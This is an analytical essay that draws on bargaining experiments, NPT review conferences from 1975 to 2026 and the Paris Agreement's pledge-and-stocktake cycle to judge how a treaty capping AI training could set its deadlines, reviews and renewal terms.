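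Keeping the old limits in force until all parties accept new ones is better than letting an agreement expire. Harstad would make these default limits very strict and expect the parties to loosen them later. A country that has invested can tolerate the strict limits, so it has a stronger bargaining position, which rewards investment. To an outsider, this could look like governments repeatedly making bold promises and backing down. In *Designing Climate Treaties*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, Harstad points out that trade agreements seldom have expiry dates but governments often renegotiate them.

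This is an argument against letting an AI cap lapse by default, as it appears to in Finke's plan. But if the cap stays in force, a government that wants it gone might refuse to sign, or leave. This part of Harstad's theory assumes that countries keep to the limits they have accepted.

The hold-up problem also looks different for AI because the main investment is in data centres, which, unlike wind farms, make a limit more painful. A government with many idle chips can argue that a low cap would cost it a great deal and ask for a higher one, so it has a reason to build more before the talks. This motive would apply even if everyone expected a renewal, unlike the sprint before expiry that Finke warns of. Harstad finds that climate treaties may have to restrict "brown technology", such as drilling equipment, for the related reason that it makes cheating more tempting.

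Harstad sees one good case for a short agreement. If many countries refuse to join, the members may prefer a short term so that they can renegotiate with a larger group. Countries thinking of staying out know that a short term would reduce investment and hurt everyone, so some of them join. For this to work, the members have to choose the duration after they know who has joined. An AI treaty could do this by leaving its term blank until, say, the United States and China had both ratified it.

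### What modest pledges gain

*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) compares two procedures for setting climate targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments bargained over one another's targets, whereas under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own pledge and makes a new one every five years. In ideal bargaining, every government gives the other members' interests the same weight as its own. A government that writes its own pledge gives their interests a lower weight, w, between 0 and 1. It still pledges somewhat more than it would like, because a weak pledge might lead others to reject the deal.

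Modest pledges make joining less of a burden, so more countries can join. In a simple version of the model, where a smaller w means more modest pledges, a group of m countries holds together only if m is no larger than 1 + 2/w, and each member contributes in proportion to w(m − 1). The largest group that holds together has three countries if w is 1, five if w is one half, and 21 if w is one tenth. At each of these sizes w(m − 1) equals 2, so each member contributes the same amount and the total grows with the number of members.

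The gain disappears if there are no more countries to attract. With only two countries, each contributes in proportion to w, so halving w halves both contributions. A cap on the largest AI training runs is close to the two-country case, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Self-written pledges make more sense for duties that many countries could take on, such as reporting AI incidents.

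In Harstad's model, the best interval is the same under both procedures and does not depend on the number of members. This fits the five-year cycles of Paris and of Kyoto's first round, but the match is little evidence that five years is a good choice. Kyoto's second round lasted eight years because the parties wanted it to end when the Paris pledges took effect. Harstad also designed the model to account for known differences between the two treaties, and acknowledges that two treaties are not much data.

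### Agreements at the last minute

Negotiators often settle just before time runs out. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker called this the deadline effect in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). In their experiments, pairs of anonymous players bargained by computer over how to divide lottery tickets, which determined each player's chance of winning a prize. If they failed to agree within several minutes, both got nothing. Many agreements came in the final seconds. The pattern held when the experimenters changed the details of the game, although the terms of the agreements shifted.

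Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In a sample Williams published in 1983, 70% of cases settled in the last thirty days before trial, and 13% on the day of trial.

The timing of agreements alone can't show that deadlines produce them. Two players who settle with five seconds left in a ten-minute game might also settle with five seconds left in a twenty-minute game. An experimenter has to vary the deadline to find out whether a tighter one helps.

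In the experiment reported in Karagözoğlu and Kocher's *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, pairs of players bargained freely over a sum of money, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Pairs with less time made similar opening proposals and concessions to those with more time, but they failed to agree more often and were less likely to agree on an equal split. The extra failures were most common among pairs whose opening proposals were far apart. The United States and China would probably start far apart too.

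A deadline can also stop negotiators from making concessions. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) uses a theoretical model to distinguish two ways this happens. Negotiators who are stalling stop making concessions for a while but resume just before the deadline, while those in a deadlock stop for good. Extending the deadline hurts negotiators who are stalling, because they wait longer, but helps those who are deadlocked. If their initial conflict is moderate, some deadline is better than none. A mediator may find it hard to tell whether two silent delegations are stalling or deadlocked.

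In a laboratory, the experimenter enforces the deadline, and players who miss it get nothing. Governments usually set their own deadlines and can move them, as the United States and South Korea did in 2010 when they postponed the transfer of wartime command of South Korean forces. The force of a diplomatic deadline therefore depends on what happens by default if governments miss it. If both would lose something they value, such as access to each other's chips or markets, both have a reason to settle.

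Marco Pinfari's *Time to Agree* (2011) compares 68 episodes of talks over territorial conflicts since the end of the Cold War. Pinfari scored each episode on features such as time pressure and complexity, then looked for combinations associated with success. Time pressure was sometimes associated with broad agreements, but only low or no time pressure was associated with durable ones. Time pressure did the most harm when decisions were complex and many issues were under discussion.

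The Northern Ireland talks of 1998 are a well-known example of a deadline that worked. The American mediator, George Mitchell, gave the parties until 9 April, and they reached the Good Friday Agreement a day late. But they had not resolved how paramilitary groups would disarm. The agreement set a two-year target for disarmament, and the Irish Republican Army did not finish until 2005. The settlement has lasted even though it left this hard question open. An AI agreement that left inspections to be negotiated later would have less time to settle them.

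Pinfari's comparison cannot establish whether tight deadlines make agreements fragile. Mediators may set them mainly when talks are already going badly or people are dying, and those talks would produce fragile agreements anyway. Still, the comparison covers governments and armed groups with a great deal at stake, and, like the experiment on time pressure, it suggests reserving tight deadlines for narrow questions. Two governments could reasonably give themselves ninety days to agree on a format for reporting AI incidents. Agreeing on the level of a cap and how to check it is closer to the complex bargains that Pinfari warns about.

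### Whether a review changes what people do

The economist Scott Barrett told a symposium at the Collège de France (2015) that in theory a review of climate pledges is "cheap talk" and should not affect behaviour. But earlier experiments had found that people respond to approval and disapproval even when it costs them nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether a review affects behaviour in a process like the one in Paris.

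The participants were 195 students at a German university, in groups of five. Each student had 20 poker chips, five worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The group did best if everyone contributed all their chips, but each student did best by keeping all of their own.

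Each group first chose a target. The students then made individual pledges and contributed chips in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see what the others did. Some groups had no review. In the other groups, the students graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

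Groups that expected a review pledged more, and in two of the three versions they also chose significantly higher targets, but their contributions did not rise significantly in any version. Contributions rose most when the review came at the end, by 19% on average, which cut the chance of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. That gain would be useful if it were real, but with about ten groups in each version, it falls just short of statistical significance (P = 0.112).

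The date of the review also changed what the students rewarded. When they graded one another straight after the pledges, a higher pledge earned a better grade. When they graded at the end, a higher pledge earned a worse grade for the same contribution, because students who had promised a lot had often failed to deliver. The average grade was 2.1 in the early review and 3.6 in the late one, where higher is worse. If governments hold an AI review soon after making their pledges, they will probably reward ambition and mistake hollow compliance for success. If they hold it after the first cap takes effect, they can compare promises with conduct, if someone can verify the conduct.

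The groups that succeeded acted early. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those 11 had a "free rider", someone who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had 1.66 free riders on average. When the other members saw that someone was giving little, they also cut back. A scheduled review could likewise lead governments to cut back if it showed that a major power was ignoring its pledge.

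Other researchers got more encouraging results when they tested a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining model in the laboratory. Pledge and review made groups more efficient in every setting they tested, including those where the theory predicts no benefit. This is probably because people who are willing to cooperate if others do can use a pledge to test their partners without risk. The pledges in that game were part of a bargaining procedure, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students could ignore theirs without penalty.

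Later studies have tested naming and shaming in more political settings. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) report survey experiments on national samples of Americans. Criticism from foreign countries increased support for complying with the Paris Agreement. It worked better against a country that had partly complied than against one that had done nothing, and a government could weaken its effect by defending itself.

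*Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (Dannenberg et al., 2023) surveyed 910 experts in climate policy and science. The experts thought that shaming would work best in countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change and ambitious pledges. Those are mostly the countries that need shaming least. The survey measured opinions, so it does not show that shaming changed any government's policy.

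### Smaller commitments, made more often

If reviews have a weak effect, governments might do better to divide their commitments into smaller pieces. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested this on 368 participants in groups of four. In each of five rounds, each participant received 100 units of money and chose how much to put into a common pool. Every unit in the pool paid half a unit to each member of the group. In some groups, participants made one decision per round. In others, they made five smaller ones and saw what their fellow group members had done after each.

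The same experiment tested a ratchet, a rule that no one may contribute less than in the previous round. The Paris Agreement has a similar rule, since each new pledge is supposed to be more ambitious than the last.

| Average contribution per round, out of 100 | One decision per round | Five decisions per round |
|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| Ratchet | 28.7 | 58.4 |

More frequent decisions roughly doubled contributions, and the ratchet made no significant difference. With one decision per round, participants under the ratchet began by giving 20.9 units, compared with 46.4 without it. They knew that a generous start would bind them even if the others gave nothing. By the last round, their contributions had risen to 35.6, while contributions without the ratchet had fallen to 11.1. The increase came too late to make up for the cautious start.

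With five decisions, a participant could give a little, see whether the others did the same, and then give more. This is Schelling's argument for splitting a large donation into small payments, and the experiment supports it. The ratchet result suggests that if an AI agreement's limits can only tighten, governments might offer very little in the first phase for fear of never being able to take it back. An agreement could reduce that fear by letting a state return to an earlier limit if inspectors found that its rival had cheated.

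Gallier and colleagues conclude that more frequent revisions would help the Paris process, but this may be premature. Their participants made more frequent contributions, saw the results immediately and could stop contributing at once. A yearly conference where ministers repeat old pledges has none of those features. An AI agreement would match the experiment more closely if each side put one more data centre under inspection every month, as long as the other did the same.

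### What students can tell us about rival states

The sums in these experiments were small. Gallier and colleagues paid an average of €13.10, and no one could have earned more than €38.50 from Barrett and Dannenberg's game. A government deciding whether to limit AI may believe that its security is at stake. It also has to satisfy its own companies and military. Unlike a student in these experiments, it can hide its actions or leave the agreement.

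The experiments can isolate the effect of a review. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the effect of the Paris Agreement will be hard to measure, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. In a laboratory, the experimenter can give some groups a review and compare them with groups that don't get one.

Some of the differences make cooperation easier for students than for states. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, every player saw exactly what everyone else had contributed, and all pledges were in the same units, but the review still had little effect on contributions. Governments reviewing an AI agreement would have to compare different kinds of commitments and might not know about a secret training run. Neither difficulty is a reason to expect a review to work better for them.

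However, experiments in which students play once for a few euros might understate what reviews can do between governments that care about their reputations. A bad grade from an anonymous student has no consequences after the session, but a bad review can embarrass a government in front of voters and allies. Diplomats also meet again, and they can threaten to withhold something the other side wants.

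*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) reports on simulated talks among members of Model United Nations associations, who practise international diplomacy. The results supported the idea that negotiating over one common commitment, such as a uniform carbon price, leads to more ambitious climate action than negotiating over individual pledges. The participants were more used to speaking for a country than ordinary volunteers are, but they were not accountable to a real one.

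## Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences, 1975 to 2026

The NPT is a harder test of scheduled reviews than any laboratory game, because its members have held eleven reviews since 1975 with their own security at stake. The treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

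### Which duties have dates

The treaty sets strict deadlines for inspection agreements but none for disarmament. According to the *Text of the Treaty* published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, founding members without nuclear weapons had 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA and another 18 months to bring it into force. Article VI only obliges members to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith" and to seek an end to the arms race "at an early date".

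Some members missed even the strict deadlines. In 2010, forty years after the treaty took effect, 18 still had no full inspection agreement in force, according to that year's final document (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Materials from Previous Review Conferences*, 2026).

Article VIII required one review conference after five years and let a majority of members call another every five years after that. In 1995 the members agreed to keep holding conferences every five years. They also decided to hold a two-week preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a conference. A review conference cannot change the treaty, because an amendment needs approval from a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

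A conference lasts about four weeks. It opens with three to five days of speeches, often by foreign ministers, and then divides into three committees, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The committees deal with disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

Hartwell and Spilman point out in *The False Binary* (2026) that the treaty gives no guidance on what document, if any, a conference should produce. The members have still tried every time to adopt a final document by consensus, with no member objecting. They have succeeded four times. Their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but they have never adopted a final document that way.

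| Year | Consensus document | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Members declared their support for the treaty and their concern about the arms race |
| 1980 | No | They disagreed over disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | They moved the most divisive issues into a separate text |
| 1990 | No | They disagreed over a commitment to negotiate a nuclear test ban |
| 1995 | No | They made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a review |
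| 2000 | Yes | They adopted 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | They disagreed over whether the 13 steps still counted, among other things |
| 2010 | Yes | They adopted a plan of 64 actions |
| 2015 | No | The United States rejected a plan for a Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia rejected wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over naming Iran |

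### The decision of 1995

Article X scheduled one binding decision for 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect. The members had to choose, by majority vote, between making the treaty permanent and extending it for one or more fixed periods. The article did not give them the option of letting it lapse.

Most members wanted a permanent treaty. Some members without nuclear weapons preferred another 25 years, because they hoped to use the next renewal to press the five nuclear-weapon states on disarmament, according to NTI's *The NPT Review Process*. Shortly before the conference, observers counted a bare majority that supported a permanent treaty. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted that this met the legal requirement but was not enough politically, since a treaty with limited means of verification depends on broad acceptance.

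The supporters of permanence therefore bargained. The members made the treaty permanent without a vote and also adopted a stronger review process, a list of disarmament aims and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

The date produced a decision because doubters could not block one by withholding consent. The best they could do was ask for something in exchange for their support. But the extension took effect immediately and permanently, while the five nuclear-weapon states could carry out their side of the bargain later or not at all. Another 25-year term would have forced a second decision in 2020 and given those five states a reason to make progress by then. It would also have had a drawback for the doubters, because a country that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours will remain bound.

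### A test ban by 1996

Only one of the disarmament aims set in 1995 had a deadline. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, was to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests "no later than 1996". The deadline sped up negotiations that its members had begun in 1994.

In August 1996, India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, three months before the end-of-1996 deadline.

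Thirty years later, the test ban treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries have to ratify it first. In 2000, 16 of them had not done so. By June 2026, nine still had not, including the United States, Russia and China (Kimball, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). Supporters have held conferences since 1999 to urge the remaining countries to ratify, and the CTBTO's *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2025) sets out arrangements for another in September 2025.

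The deadline required negotiators to finish the text of the test-ban treaty but set no date for national parliaments to ratify it, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. The treaty has probably still made testing harder to justify. From 1999 to mid-2026, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon, although the United States alleges that China did so in 2020.

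### The 13 steps and a promise made three times

The record is worse for a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in weapons. In 1995 the members called for negotiations to start immediately and finish soon. In 2000 they regretted that this had not happened and urged the Conference on Disarmament to aim for a treaty within five years. In 2010 they again called for negotiations to begin immediately, but there is still no treaty. The Conference on Disarmament needs consensus even to adopt a programme of work, so one country can block negotiations from starting.

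That five-year target was the only date in the 13 practical steps of 2000. Other steps soon failed. The members had called for START II, an American-Russian treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, to enter into force soon, but it never did. They had also called for preserving and strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

At the 2005 conference the American delegation would not accept the 13 steps as a starting point, while many other countries wanted to build on them. The three committees could not agree on any substantive text. Hartwell and Spilman recount that the political scientist Harald Müller called the conference the biggest failure in the treaty's history.

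### How much of the 2010 plan members carried out

The 2010 conference succeeded by splitting its document in two. The members adopted 64 future actions by consensus, and the president took sole responsibility for the section reviewing the past, on which the members disagreed.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group, then tracked what governments did. *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) graded each action using evidence up to February 2015.

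| Part of the plan | Moving forward | Limited progress | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament (22 actions) | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation (24 actions) | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Nuclear energy (18 actions) | 11 | 6 | 1 |

The best grade meant only that states were making progress. The group's 2012 report, described by Pressenza, also counted five successful disarmament actions out of 22, so the total had not risen in three years.

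These grades come from campaigners who want faster disarmament, and vague verbs such as "encourage" left them a lot of room for judgement. Comparing the parts of the plan also makes non-proliferation look more successful than it was, because most of its actions asked states to continue what they were already doing. But a separate study from a research centre, *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (Mukhatzhanova, 2015), also found "very limited" progress on disarmament. Britain had announced a cut in its arsenal, and the United States and Russia were reducing their deployed weapons under New START, but all five nuclear-weapon states were modernising their forces.

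Under one disarmament action, the five nuclear-weapon states were asked to report on their progress to the preparatory meeting in 2014. All five did so, on a standard form. According to Mukhatzhanova, most of the information was already public. The United States gave the size of its stockpile and the number of warheads it had dismantled, but China gave no specifics about its arsenal. The deadline produced five reports but could not force a government to reveal what it wanted to hide, so the result was close to hollow compliance.

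In February 2015 the five nuclear-weapon states called the whole plan a long-term roadmap. Most of the actions had no date, so nobody could show that they were late. Mukhatzhanova suggested adding specific targets and timelines to some of them.

### The Middle East conference that did not meet in 2012

The 2010 document did set a clear date for one meeting, a 2012 conference on creating a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The UN Secretary-General, the United States, Russia and Britain were to convene it, and every state in the region was to attend. The conveners appointed an organiser and found a host country. But the states of the region had to accept the arrangements freely, and Israel had not agreed to the plan because it had never joined the NPT. In December 2012 the conveners postponed the conference without setting a new date.

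A few months later Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting, the first walkout in the treaty's history according to Gandenberger and colleagues. Its delegation objected that other governments expected Egypt to honour concessions it had made in exchange for an outcome they had not delivered. From late 2013 the organiser held several rounds of talks with states in the region, but they ended without an agenda or a date.

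The missed date made the failure obvious and gave Egypt something specific to protest, which a vague aim would not have done. But no one could use it to get the necessary governments to attend. In 2018 Arab states turned to the UN General Assembly, which voted to convene its own conference. That conference met in 2019 without Israel.

### Who blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022

The 2015 conference broke down over the same issue. Its draft document would have required the UN Secretary-General to convene the Middle East conference by 1 March 2016. The United States refused to accept this, with support from Britain and Canada. Hartwell and Spilman mention another explanation, that so many members disliked the draft that it might have failed even if this dispute had been settled.

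The pandemic delayed the next conference from 2020 to August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The members nearly agreed on a draft with 187 paragraphs about the past and 102 about the future (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). At the last minute, Russia demanded changes to the passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces occupied, and was the only member to block the document.

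The members agreed in 2022 to set up a working group on improving the review process. But the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference ended without recommendations or a decision on reform, as Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* reports. That was not necessarily a bad sign for the conference, since the preparatory meetings before the successful 2000 conference had also failed.

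### Four weeks in New York in 2026

The 2026 conference opened on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran in less than a year. New START had expired in February, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

The president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid a rush at the end by circulating a short draft unusually early. He followed it with four revisions. In the final week he asked delegates to comment on the text in order, and they used up two full sessions without finishing the preamble, Elbahtimy writes.

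The first draft had 13 pages and the last had eight, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the two. The material that disappeared included:

- references to the urgency of disarmament
- criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals
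- the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle the five to keep nuclear weapons permanently
- references to a successor to New START, and to a pause in producing fissile material
- a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The last draft called on them to hold a "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that Article VI already obliges them to negotiate, so the draft asked for less than the treaty requires. Other members kept a passage supporting the test ban, despite American opposition.

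Viet also dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected. He issued the last draft at midnight, as the final day began. Only one paragraph was still in brackets, which usually mark text that members have not agreed on. It stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

The United States insisted that the draft name Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and also objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites had been removed. Viet could have put the draft forward and forced one of the two countries to block it in public, but he chose not to. He said afterwards that no single state had blocked consensus.

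The American delegate blamed Iran, while Kimball put more weight on Washington's demands. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that several governments were ready to obstruct the document and that another dispute might have blocked it even without this one.

The United States then proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Russia, China and Iran refused, and China's delegate objected to picking out one part of a package. The section had already been weakened. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), earlier drafts required the nuclear-weapon states to present reports for open discussion in every review cycle, but the last draft required them to present reports only in the next cycle, and in a "private plenary".

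The Netherlands and other states also proposed holding the next conference in 2030, after two preparatory meetings instead of three. This proposal needed consensus too, and it failed. The next conference will be in 2031.

### Repeated promises and a surviving treaty

Critics say the cycle lets the five nuclear-weapon states renew their promises every five years instead of keeping them. The fissile material ban fits this description well, as does the test ban after 1996. In 2015 the five and some of their allies wanted to "roll over" the 2010 plan for at least another cycle, according to Gandenberger and colleagues. By 2026 the criticism was partly out of date, because the five would have reaffirmed the earlier decisions in general terms but no longer wanted to repeat much of the detail.

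It is harder to show that the reviews themselves delayed disarmament. The largest cuts in nuclear weapons since the 1980s came from American and Russian decisions, many of them made under bilateral treaties. When relations between the two countries worsened, the cuts slowed, whether or not the latest review had succeeded. Hartwell and Spilman find no clear relationship between a consensus document and later progress.

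Defenders answer that the review cycle keeps some 190 states reporting and debating together, which is a slight overstatement. Flatoff and Kimball counted diplomats from only 130 of the treaty's 191 members at the 2026 conference, and the nuclear-weapon states' reports have often lacked detail.

A failed conference can still be useful. Proposals from the 1990 conference later contributed to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access and was in use in 102 countries by 2010. This may be the best evidence for defenders of the reviews, because it shows that arguments at a review can change how governments verify a treaty even when they cannot agree on a final document.

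The defenders are also right that failure has not ended the treaty. Membership grew from 187 states in 2000 to 191, and North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. As Chatham House notes, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared.

However, little of this can be credited to the reviews. The treaty has been permanent since 1995, and IAEA inspections continue between conferences under separate agreements. Elbahtimy calls the argument that the missing documents don't matter "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its members' continued political commitment. If that commitment is weakening, some governments might quietly prepare to build weapons long before leaving the treaty, and counting members would not reveal this.

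### Consensus and the calendar

The conferences of 1985, 2000 and 2010 reached agreement under the same five-year calendar and habit of consensus, so neither can by itself explain the deadlock. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union chose to protect the treaty, even though their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq. In 2026 the United States and Iran each preferred no document to one with wording about Iran that it opposed.

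Because members decided by consensus, that preference determined the outcome. If they had been willing to vote, Russia could not have blocked the 2022 document alone, and they might have adopted the 2026 section on the review process despite three objections. The two clearest successes since 1990 both came from decisions that a minority could not block. In 1995 a majority was enough to extend the treaty, and in 1996 the General Assembly adopted the test ban after India had blocked it in Geneva.

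The fixed schedule made compromise harder by bringing the members together soon after wars had begun in 2022 and 2026. It also put little pressure on them to settle, because the treaty stays in force and another conference follows whether they agree or not. Players in the bargaining experiments got nothing if they missed the deadline, whereas governments that miss this one lose only a document that few of them treat as legally binding.

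Voting would have its own limits. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A majority can extend a treaty, adopt a text or convene a meeting, but it cannot make another country give up its warheads. If most of the large data centres belonged to two countries, a majority could not make them accept a cap on AI training either. This helps explain why the MIRI draft copies the NPT's review conference but leaves amendments to the United States and China.

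## The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle of pledges and stocktakes

The Paris Agreement of 2015 also follows a five-year schedule, but it avoids the problem that caused most NPT reviews to fail, because no government can block another's climate pledge. If scheduled reviews can change what governments do, the effect should be easier to see here than in a treaty whose members must agree on every word.

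### From stocktake to pledge

The agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and preferably to 1.5°C. Its cycle has four steps:

1. Governments assess their collective progress. Article 14 requires this global stocktake every five years. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023, and the next is due to end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028.
2. Each government writes a new pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution". Under Article 4 it owes one every five years. Each pledge has to go beyond the last, reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and take account of the stocktake.
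3. Governments submit their pledges 9 to 12 months before that year's summit, so that the UN climate secretariat has time to add them up in a synthesis report.
4. They carry out their plans and report on progress, and the next stocktake begins.

The stocktake always ends about two years before the summit where new pledges are due. Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues explain in *GST in NDCs* (2026) that the agreement's architects wanted the stocktake to inform governments and press them to promise more. But governments largely decide for themselves what to promise, and the agreement requires them to submit a pledge but not to achieve it.

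The Dubai stocktake found that the world was not on track to limit warming to 1.5°C. It called on governments to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030, move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems, and revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2024.

### Fifteen pledges by the deadline

The 2025 summit, COP30, opened in Belém, Brazil, on 10 November, so the pledges were due nine months earlier, on 10 February. Only 15 of the 195 parties met the deadline, according to IISD (2025), a Canadian research institute, though the compliance committee's figures imply 18. The countries that missed the deadline produced 83% of global emissions.

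| Date | Parties with a new pledge | Share of global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 15 | 17% |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | About 30% |
| 9 November 2025 (eve of COP30) | 113 | About 69% |
| August 2026 | 154 | 71% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | Not stated |

The UNFCCC secretariat's summary of the pledges, *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), gives the September count, and Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) gives the November 2025 count. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared for the COP31 summit, gives the latest total, which leaves 27 of the 194 parties remaining after the United States withdrew in January 2026 without a new pledge.

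The United States was one of the 15 parties that met the deadline. The outgoing administration submitted its pledge in December 2024, but within weeks a new administration announced that it would leave the agreement, so the timing of the pledge was a very poor guide to what the country would do.

The pace of submissions suggests that governments were responding to dates other than the February deadline. Only eight parties submitted between early April and mid-July 2025. Another 33 did so by 2 October, around the cut-off for inclusion in the synthesis report. Then 49 parties submitted between the end of September and the eve of the summit, although 28 of those were the European Union and its member states, which submit one pledge together. Missing the February date had no visible consequence, whereas a government that came to Belém without a pledge would have had to explain itself to journalists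 and other delegations. Participants in bargaining experiments also rush to agree before a deadline, but here the governments rushed to meet the summit rather than the official date.

### What lateness cost

Four days before the deadline, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said it made sense for governments to take "a bit more time" to write first-rate plans. He gave September as the latest useful month for submitting them. He may have been realistic, since most governments were clearly going to be late, but he was also telling them that the deadline could move.

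The agreement's compliance committee works in a "non-punitive" way. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), the committee opened cases in April 2025 on the 171 parties that had submitted nothing for the round. It wrote to them, asked about their difficulties and offered to put them in touch with sources of help. It couldn't fine them or extend the deadline.

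Many of the replies described real obstacles, such as missing emissions data, delayed funding, a change of government or armed conflict. A penalty would not have helped a country at war count its emissions. But the European Union had the money and data it needed, and it still did not submit its pledge until the autumn.

More than 45 parties had not answered the committee by October 2025. By July 2026, 45 countries still had no new pledge and 12 had ignored repeated letters, according to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). The committee's next step was to invite the 12 to a meeting. C2ES (2026), an American climate policy group, credits the committee with aiding 106 late submissions. The committee probably helped some small governments, but many of the late parties would have submitted before the summit anyway, so the total is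 a poor measure of what the letters achieved.

The countries yet to submit their pledges have even avoided a collective reprimand. The draft of COP31's main political decision would have urged them to submit "as soon as possible", but the summit failed to reach consensus on that decision in November 2026.

Late pledges weakened the review. The 2025 synthesis report covered about 30% of global emissions, and the secretariat wrote that it could not draw wide-ranging global conclusions from so little data. The secretariat had to publish an update as that year's climate summit opened.

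An AI agreement could tolerate less delay. A nine-month delay in submitting a climate pledge changes the temperature very little. But under the MIRI draft, a state's willingness to stop training would depend on seeing its rivals declare their large chip clusters on time. If most parties were nine months late, the others might reasonably conclude that the agreement had failed.

### The argument over what was due

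The compliance committee also had to decide what would count as a new pledge. Article 4 requires "successive" pledges, and at the April 2025 meeting the members read the word in three ways:

- Some thought that a new pledge must, in principle, run to a later date than the current one. In practice that meant 2035, although an earlier decision by the parties only encourages governments to choose that year.
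- Others thought that it could keep the old end date if it went further in some other way.
- A third group thought that the word could simply mean a pledge made every five years and informed by the stocktake.

Suppose a country had promised to cut its emissions by 40% by 2030, and in 2025 it raised that target to 45% by 2030. On the first reading, it would still have to submit a pledge. It would have met its obligation on the second reading, and also on the third if it took the stocktake into account. A neighbour that kept its target at 40% but moved the year to 2035 would satisfy the first reading without promising a deeper cut. Article 4 separately requires progress, but the committee has no mandate to judge the content of a pledge.

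The committee's members did agree that a new pledge must postdate the stocktake's outcome, adopted on 13 December 2023. They also agreed that a country meets Article 4's separate requirement to "maintain" a pledge if it has one in the public registry that covers the present year. All 195 parties met that requirement, including the 130 that still owed a new pledge in October 2025. Some governments submitted documents that they did not describe as pledges, and the committee recommended that the secretariat ask them what they had meant.

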